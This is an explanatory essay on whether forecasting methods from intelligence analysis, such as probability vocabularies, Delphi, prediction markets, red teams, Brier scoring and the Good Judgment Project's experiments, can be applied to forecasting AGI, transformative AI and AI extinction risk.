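# Can forecasting methods from intelligence analysis be applied to advanced AI?

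## What intelligence forecasting does and what is asked about advanced AI

Strategic intelligence is the analysis of foreign actors, trends and threats for presidents, ministers, military commanders and their staffs, usually looking months or years ahead. Much of what these readers want to know is secret or has not happened yet, such as whether one country will invade another, whether a leader will last the year, or how many missiles a rival will have in a decade. Since the early Cold War, analysts and the researchers who advise them have developed several methods for answering such questions. They write scenarios, collect expert judgments, run markets and polls on future events, and appoint red teams to attack a conclusion before anyone relies on it. Forecasters now apply most of these methods to advanced AI, to estimate when machines will match people at most kinds of work and how that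 would affect economies and governments.

Forecasting is one of three functions of an analyst's job that *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) names, along with forming judgments and generating insights. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) gives some of the questions from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, such as whether a given candidate would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, whether China's economy would grow faster than a stated rate in a given quarter, and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Each question has a deadline and an answer that anyone can eventually look up.

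Many questions that reach analysts are less clear-cut. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, described an officer briefing on aerial photographs of a new airfield. The length of the runway was a fact. The officer judged with about 90 percent certainty that the airfield was military, though somebody on the ground knew whether it was. Whether the foreign government would lengthen the runway was harder to judge, because it might not have decided yet, in which case nobody knew the answer.

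### Odds in words

Kent's essay grew out of an embarrassing misunderstanding over a March 1951 estimate, in which the Board called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour of an attack, and the planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board what they had meant. They had all agreed to the sentence, but their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

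A case with worse consequences came ten years later. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at around 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Kent's remedy was a short table that tied five phrases to five ranges of probability. He had first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but soon decided this was folly because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. He also wanted to reserve the word "possible", used on its own, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted because they thought fixed terms gave language a bogus precision and made the prose poorer, and Kent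 gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

The poets had a serious objection to numbers, which was that a number may look more rigorous than the thinking behind it when the evidence is thin. The US National Intelligence Council still gave this reason for using words in 2007, and a leading textbook of the field asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. According to Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages beside selected judgments in January 1976, with a letter for confidence in the sources. It then surveyed 750 readers, and of the 128 who replied, a majority liked the percentages but few liked the letters. The practice continued until at least August 1977 and then faded. Its sponsors had left office, and one analyst from the period also blamed inadequate training and a failure to track which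 judgments had proved accurate.

Intelligence agencies returned to fixed terms for probability after two large failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons prompted Congress to demand in 2004 that someone evaluate how intelligence products express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. Its later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, contains seven probability bands that closely resemble Kent's.

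| Term in Directive 203 | Range | Nearest term in Kent's table | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | none | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

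The directive also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence is how well supported the estimate of that chance is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. ODNI therefore forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also tells analysts to weigh alternative explanations and, where appropriate, to name indicators, which are observable events chosen in advance because they would change the probability of a larger outcome.

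Analysts do not always follow the rule. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian election interference, which included a scale of fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official scale, and proposes cutting it to four bands. That estimate rests on one person's memory, and the article gives no data for its claim that wider bands would make analysts more accurate. Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts and found that coarser categories lose accuracy.

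### Four families of methods

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners use it to work out what they would do, without having to give it a probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this with defence planning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because the war is plausible, would matter enormously and would demand a lot of preparation. Kent's bare "possible" had the same purpose. A set of scenarios is hard to judge right or wrong afterwards, and people who value the method usually say its benefit is that it prepares users for more than one future.

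Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or dates from specialists. The simplest form is a survey that asks each person once. The best-known elaborate form is Delphi, and *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its three features. Participants answer by questionnaire and do not learn who said what. The organisers run several rounds, showing everyone a statistical summary of the previous round before each new one. They then report a statistic, such as the median, as the group's view. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend or reconsider it. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or talkative member from dominating the group.

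Delphi began at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force, and its first subject was nuclear war. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* relates that Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and by the last round they ranged from 167 to 360. Dalkey reports that most such exercises converge, but convergence shows only that the experts' answers moved closer together, and no outcome ever tested the bomb estimate. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also for RAND, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The CIA had already run a Delphi study of future Soviet strategic military objectives in 1971.

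Prediction markets and prediction polls draw on larger and less select crowds. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 40 cents, observers can read the price as a probability of roughly 40 percent. A trader who thinks the probability is 60 percent will buy, which pushes the price up. In a prediction poll, participants submit probabilities instead of trading. The platform scores them and combines their forecasts with a formula, often giving more weight to people who have done well before. Both methods need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. US intelligence has tried prediction markets on its own staff; Marchio dates an experimental one to 2010.

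In intelligence work, a red team is a group assigned to challenge an analysis or argue from an adversary's point of view. (AI companies also use the term for testing a model for harmful outputs, which is a different activity.) If someone had appointed a red team for the 1951 Yugoslav estimate, its members might have planned the invasion as Moscow would, or looked for evidence that Stalin did not intend to invade. They would have produced objections and alternatives, but perhaps no numerical estimate. Stebbins and colleagues count red-team analysis among the structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that agencies teach to expose assumptions and alternatives.

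### Scoring a forecast

Numbers allow scoring. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 70 percent:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1. Because errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so should expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 plus 0.3 × 0.49). If the same forecaster says 90 percent to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.25.

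A good score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast ten possible coups, seven of which take place. Anna gave every coup a 70 percent probability, so she is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, and her average score is 0.21. Ben gave 90 percent to the seven that happened and 10 percent to the three that did not. His calibration is slightly off, since the events he gave 90 percent happened every time, but his average score is a much better 0.01 and his forecasts are more useful.

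Forecasts made in words are hard to score. An analyst who wrote "likely" under Directive 203 may have meant 55 percent or 80. If the event happens, a forecast of 55 percent scores about 0.20 and one of 80 percent scores 0.04, but we can't know which score to give the analyst. Scoring numerical forecasts also answers the textbook's question about 6 in 10 and 7 in 10, because over enough forecasts the scores show whether a person's distinction between the two carries any information. A single outcome provides almost no evidence about calibration, and a score means little until someone else has answered the same questions, because some questions are easy.

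### What people ask about advanced AI

Most public argument about the future of AI is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI will arrive. AGI is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues use roughly this definition, which they trace to the charter of the AI company OpenAI, but they list several others that differ widely. Some compare the machine with a typical worker and others with the best human professionals. A related term from expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence", appears in their report with two meanings: machines that outperform people at every task, and machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be about as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often translate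 this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

The definitions reflect a difference in what the forecaster is watching for. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, and a forecaster needs to specify which one a forecast is about.

In the first stage, an AI system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. A forecaster might ask, "Before 2030, will an AI system complete, without human help, a software project that takes a skilled team several weeks?" The second stage is deployment, when the capability is part of widely used products or working routines. A question might be, "By the end of 2032, will a quarter of large US companies use such systems for work that their staff used to do?" In the last stage, society measurably changes. A question about this stage has to name a statistic, for example, "In any year before 2045, will US labour productivity grow at more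 than twice its average rate for the 2010s?"

These questions also differ in whether anyone could already know the answer. If a company has the capability and has kept it secret, the first question resembles Kent's military airfield, because somebody knows the answer. The productivity question is closer to the runway extension, because it depends on what millions of firms, workers and legislators will do, and most of them have not decided yet.

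Much apparent disagreement comes from comparing forecasts of different stages. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both can be right if fifteen years pass between the first capable system and a visible effect on jobs. Such a gap has precedent in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gap may be much shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The two forecasters may still disagree about the length of the gap, but comparing 2030 with 2045 won't show whether they do. Differing definitions also don't explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same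 data, still reach very different conclusions.

### What "transfer" would mean

The claim that a method from intelligence analysis transfers to these questions can mean one or more of several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Applying these methods successfully to AI may mean making forecasts more accurate. In that case, people who use a method should earn lower Brier scores on AI questions than people who don't, or than a simple rule such as extending the recent trend. Only resolved questions can be scored, which for now favours capability questions with short deadlines over questions about society in 2045.

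Applying these methods to advanced AI may mean better calibrated uncertainty. An official who hears "70 percent" wants to know whether events this forecaster rates at 70 percent happen about seven times in ten. Showing that takes a long record of forecasts on comparable questions, including some that look as far ahead as the official needs to. AGI will arrive at most once, so the record has to come from other events, and someone has to argue that those events are similar enough.

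Or it may mean better decisions, which scores alone cannot establish, because a forecast can be accurate without being useful. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who is given a 20 percent chance of some event learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Conversely, a scenario with no probability attached might lead a ministry to write an emergency plan that it later needs. Showing that a method improves decisions would require comparing what officials chose, and how it turned out, with and without the method. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 survey fell well short of that. It found that a majority of 128 readers liked percentages and felt more confident in what they read, but it did not establish whether any of them made better decisions.

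## Arguments that the methods should or should not transfer

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI's arrival, so the case for using intelligence methods on such questions has to rest partly on argument. That argument has three premises:

1. People who forecast AI face the same difficulties as intelligence analysts: partial and secret evidence, sources with an interest in the answer, few precedents, divided experts, and decisions that cannot wait.
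2. The methods work in intelligence analysis despite these difficulties.
3. They work by correcting errors of judgment, such as overconfidence, which people make whatever the subject.

If all of this is true, the methods should also improve forecasts about AI.

### Testing the premises

The two fields resemble each other, most of all in their secrecy. The best data on how much AI systems are speeding up AI research, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the AI companies. Sarma and colleagues add that much of the public evidence comes from researchers at these companies, who have reasons to play up AI's contribution. Test results can have the same problem. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new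 model's results. An intelligence analyst who relies on a defector's account of a weapons programme faces a similar problem, because the defector knows more than outsiders do and wants to be believed.

Experts also disagree about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put it at 0.1 percent and a concerned group at 25 percent.

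A spy or a satellite might find the answer to many intelligence questions, such as the one about Kent's airfield. But the central dispute about AGI is whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough or someone will need to invent something new. An informant inside an AI company couldn't settle that, because nobody there knows the answer either.

It is also doubtful that the methods work well enough in intelligence for the argument to succeed. In *The Limits of Prediction*, an essay in a CIA journal, the analyst Bobby W. (2019) argues that analysts do well when they extend a present pattern a short way ahead. For example, they can forecast that a government that has answered airstrikes with proxy terrorist attacks will probably do so again. But he argues that even the most experienced analysts might as well guess at random when they have to forecast a break with the past, something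 wholly new, or change over many years. In 1983 the director of central intelligence formed a panel to study estimates that had preceded historic surprises. The panel found that the worst estimates gave a single outcome based on the prevailing wisdom, and blamed a "prejudice toward continuity".

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports more encouraging results from their team, the Good Judgment Project, which won the 2011–2015 intelligence tournament. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 events, and 86 percent of the team's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because always answering "no" would also be right most of the time if most of the questions were about changes that seldom happen. A fairer comparison is with the plain average of a control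 group's forecasts, which the team's best formula beat by as much as 60 percent.

The methods have a good record on well-defined questions with deadlines. The arrival of AGI would be wholly new and a break with the past, and it may be decades away, so it has every feature that Bobby W. thinks causes analysts to fail.

The premise about errors of judgment has more support. Mellers and colleagues found that the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, and that the top performers stayed accurate across a wide range of topics. They trained people to consider several reference classes (sets of past cases that supply a starting probability), average different estimates and watch for overconfidence, none of which is specific to geopolitics.

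Correcting errors of judgment improves forecasts only as far as the evidence allows. Suppose the evidence on a question supports a probability of 60 percent, and an overconfident forecaster says 90. The expected Brier score is 0.33. Training that corrects the overconfidence and brings the forecast down to 60 percent improves the score to 0.24, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would get by saying 50 percent.

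It is also unclear whose judgment to train. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers lack expertise in forecasting, superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) lack expertise in AI, and there are no data on how much weight to give each group.

### When forecasters can become skilled

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project saw forecasting as a skill that takes long practice. Practice works when people face many questions, learn the answers quickly, have past cases to compare with, and cannot dispute the outcomes. The tournament met these conditions, but questions about AI vary widely in how well they meet them.

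| Condition | Near-term AI capabilities | Laws, employment and adoption | Arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions | Yes, as new models and tests appear | Yes, across countries and industries | No, it happens at most once |
| Quick feedback | Usually within months or a few years | Months for many laws, years for employment | None before the event |
| Usable reference classes | Recent trends, which may break | Earlier bills and technologies | Two or three revolutions, none caused by AI |
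| Clear outcomes | Yes, if the question names a test | Often, from official records | No agreed definition |

Questions about near-term capabilities come closest to tournament conditions, and tournaments have begun to score people on them. But a clear question can still be of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives an example from Metaculus, a prediction poll where more than 1,300 forecasters put the probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. The resolution criteria defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96 percent estimate but think the definition is too weak to matter for policy, because exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers.

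Questions about society look more like an analyst's usual work. An analyst who has spent years forecasting whether parliaments will ratify treaties can reasonably try to forecast whether Congress will require licences for large AI models by a given date. Earlier bills provide a reference class, and the public record will show the answer. Questions about jobs and productivity are harder to resolve. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A question that relied on the programmers' reports would have resolved the wrong way. Reference classes based on how firms adopted earlier technologies may also fail if, as some researchers expect, future AI systems help firms to adopt them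 faster.

The arrival of transformative AI meets none of the conditions. Forecasters cannot learn from getting it wrong, and *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) lists earlier reviews that judged expert timelines unreliable. Forecasters could instead predict a series of near-term milestones, such as test scores, that would make transformative AI more likely. They can build a track record on these milestones, but they still need a theory of how much closer each one brings transformative AI, and experts disagree about that theory.

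### What averaging can do

Most of the methods combine several people's judgments, because errors in different directions cancel out. Errors cancel less when people make the same mistakes.

Suppose n forecasters each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive. Each person's error has variance s², which measures the typical squared size of the error, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which is rs², and divide by n²:

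variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the crowd grows, but r stays the same. The table gives the share of one person's error variance that remains in the average.

| Correlation r | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
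| 0.6 | 64% | 60.4% | 60.0% |

If one person's typical error is ten years, the average of 100 people with unrelated errors will typically be off by one year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be off by about five and a half years (the square root of 0.307, times ten), which is about as accurate as the average of only three people with unrelated errors. Adding another 900 people hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

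The value of 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors are for an event that has not happened. But there is good reason to expect a correlation well above zero. AI forecasters read the same test results and the same influential models, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. If the whole group reads too much into test scores, asking more of its members will not reveal the mistake.

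The same problem affects more elaborate formulas. The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasters' odds and then raised the result to a power. A power above 1 pushes the group's forecast towards 0 or 100 percent, because each member may know something the others do not. With a power of 2, for example, a group forecast of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. If the members all rely on the same facts, this adjustment makes the group's forecast overconfident. The project could estimate the right power from its resolved forecasts, but there are no resolved forecasts of AGI.

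### The objection to extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments basing policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They do not object to making such estimates as an academic exercise, or to forecasting AI milestones. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation that reasonable people can accept. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

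One way to justify a forecast is to point to past cases. Car insurers can do this, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent or so depending on which drivers they use for comparison. A country's exit from the eurozone would have no exact precedent, but forecasters can compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal says that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny probability of extinction, but it would describe present technology, not the future technology that people worry about.

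A reliable theory can also justify a forecast. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to extinction.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record, but ordinary scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except when it is below 1 percent, in which case they report 1 percent. The second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003, and it would take on the order of a trillion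 forecasts to show reliably who is better.

This calculation overstates the problem because it mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Someone who suspects the second forecaster can look only at the events rated at 1 percent. Out of 1,600 of these, about 16 should happen if the forecasts are right, but only about eight will. Chance seldom produces so large a gap, so this check can detect a habit of inflating small risks. But no one can show that a forecaster who is well calibrated on 1,600 rare floods and coups is also well calibrated on extinction, so a simpler objection remains, which is the lack of comparable cases.

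Narayanan and Kapoor do not think averaging forecasts helps either, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. This is the shared mistake from the formula above, but their evidence for which way it skews forecasts is mostly a plausible story about who enters these fields. Disagreement between groups is easier to show. In one 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

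One reply is that people often forecast unique events, and that Mellers and colleagues have shown in a forecasting tournament that people can do this well. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. The tournament's events were unique but resembled many other events, so the reply supports forecasting a question about an AI law but gives little support for forecasting extinction.

Aryeh Englander also replied, in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their answer in the essay is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict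 freedom, a political principle that readers can accept or reject without knowing the size of the risk.

Defenders of numerical estimates can also argue that officials who refuse them will use words instead, and that "negligible" is as vague as Kent's "serious possibility". But officials can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent.

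Lohn proposes keeping the numbers but using more than one. For example, someone might have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is perhaps one third. But the observer knows only that at least one side has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower bound of 1/6 the Belief and the upper bound of 4/6 the Plausibility. The difference between them measures the observer's ignorance.

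Applied to AI, the method can show ignorance that a single probability hides. Two experts may both put the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent. One may assign 25 percent to evidence for catastrophe, 75 percent to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance. The other may assign 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent to ignorance. The ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same, but the second expert hardly knows anything. An official would want to know which expert gave the estimate. However, the method does not supply the missing evidence. Lohn suggests that an analyst could discount an expert's figures by the expert's reliability, say 30 percent, but extinction forecasts have no track record from which to calculate that reliability.

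### Planning for forecasts to fail

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a report on US defence planning, Richard Danzig advises relying less on forecasts. He accepts that people will always make long-range predictions and should try to improve them, but he wants planners to assume that these predictions will probably be wrong. He lists what US defence planners failed to foresee in 1990, including the break-up of the Soviet Union, the rapid rise of China, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cites Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts and more than 27,000 questions, which found few signs that expertise made forecasts better calibrated or more discriminating.

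Danzig thinks better forecasts will not solve this, because each success leads people to ask harder questions. If analysts correctly tell a national security adviser that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon, the adviser will ask when, how many, and whether it will fit on a missile. Predicting when an event will happen is usually harder than predicting whether it will. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. This is a problem for forecasting AI, because people usually ask for dates. In Danzig's view, using several scenarios is better than using one, but reality may match none of them.

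Danzig's alternative is to buy things that will be useful after a surprise. He recommends making decisions faster while postponing those that can wait, building factories that can switch products, choosing adaptable equipment, replacing it sooner, and paying for rival designs. One example is a vaccine programme run by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. Its researchers developed a production method rather than trying to guess the next epidemic. Danzig says the method can produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

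A government could treat AI the same way by hiring technical staff who can test whatever system appears next, instead of designing one test for the danger that today's forecasters expect. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of investment because it is worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, it assumes there is time to react. In Iraq, the threat from roadside bombs was plain by 2005 at the latest, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. A similar delay could be ruinous if AI capabilities advance within months or if the damage is irreversible. Second, planners still need to forecast what kind of surprise to prepare for. Building a flexible vaccine factory requires predicting that diseases will matter, though not which ones. Danzig accepts this and says that people must both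 make predictions and plan for those predictions to fail.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts, which is called reflexivity. The best-known example in technology is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The industry then used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI could likewise attract money and talent that bring it sooner. Indicators can be reflexive too. If everyone watches one test to see how close AGI is, companies have a reason to train their systems for that test, which would make the scores less informative.

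Intelligence warnings often prevent the events they predict. Suppose that in 1951 the Board of National Estimates had told the State Department that an attack on Yugoslavia was 65 percent likely, that Washington had sent weapons, and that Moscow had called off its plans as a result. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50 percent forecast, even though the warning had helped prevent the attack. Public warnings about AI could also prevent what they describe, if they lead to better safeguards. But a classified estimate goes to a few officials on one side, whereas public AI forecasts reach investors, regulators and the AI companies, who may respond in opposite directions, so their net effect is much harder to predict.

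Reflexivity, where a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, can make accuracy and usefulness conflict. Suppose an attack has a 65 percent probability if nobody warns of it, and every 10 points in the published forecast reduce the real probability by 5 points because defenders take higher numbers more seriously. If analysts publish 65 percent, the real probability falls to about 33 percent, so their forecast is badly calibrated. An accurate forecast would be about 43 percent, the one figure that remains true after people react to it, but publishing it would leave the attack more likely than publishing 65 percent.

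Analysts can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for example "65 percent if we do nothing, 30 percent if we send weapons." That is more useful to an official, but only one of the conditions will occur, so only half of the forecast can be scored. For AI it is also hard to say what "if we do nothing" means. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids, whose paths do not depend on us unless we try to deflect them. AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline without safety measures. A forecaster has to write a specific policy into the question, such as a law that requires outside testing by a given date, and forecast what would happen with and without it.

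## Controlled experiments on training, teams and structured techniques

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament that tested several of these methods in randomised experiments. The National Academy of Sciences had just urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and sent IARPA a probability for every open question every day. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as level playing fields that show which people, teams or algorithms forecast best on which topics.

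The Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that after two years the project had beaten the plain average of a benchmark group by about 70 percent, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA then stopped funding the other four.

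The project trained people, put them in teams, picked out the best of them and combined their forecasts with formulas, so its win alone does not show which of these methods mattered. But its entry also included experiments that can separate the effects of some of them.

### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions in its first year. Some people received no training. Others spent about 45 minutes on scenario training, which taught them to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. The rest spent the same time on probability training, which covered reference classes, averaging and overconfidence. Within each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other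 people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. Another 653 people traded in a prediction market.

In the second year the project kept only what had worked best. It compared probability training with no training, and teams with people working alone. Over the two years the project asked 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average.

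The project used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Scores therefore range from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table gives average second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
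| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8 percent, teamwork improved scores by about 18 percent, and the two together improved them by about 28 percent. These figures are rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer, and some questions were easier than others. The researchers adjusted for this in their main tests and still found that both training and teamwork helped. Over all four years of the tournament, people working alone who had received an hour or less of training scored between 6 and 12 percent better than those who had received none.

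Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on the 199 events. Training had a correlation of −0.17 with the Brier score, and team membership had one of −0.30 (negative because lower scores are better). Squaring these correlations shows that training explains about 3 percent of the variation between forecasters and team membership about 9 percent. The correlation for teams was stronger than those for intelligence and political knowledge, which were both −0.22, and an agency can put its analysts into teams more easily than it can raise their intelligence.

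Training reduced overconfidence mostly by lowering people's confidence, while working in teams did so mostly by raising the share of right answers. Moore and colleagues found this by comparing how sure people were of the answer they thought most likely with how often it was right, using 494,552 forecasts from three years. Untrained people working alone were 64.9 percent sure on average and right 60.7 percent of the time. Trained teams were 64.3 percent sure and right 63.6 percent of the time, so they had almost no overconfidence.

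Team members were also taught to give reasons, criticise each other constructively and keep standards of evidence high, so the experiment did not separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of these lessons. A panel of experts without such lessons might do worse. Some people worked alone but could see others' forecasts, which resemble the statistical summary in a Delphi exercise. They did better than people who worked alone without seeing others' forecasts, but worse than the teams. This suggests that part of a team's advantage comes from exchanging articles and arguments, not only numbers.

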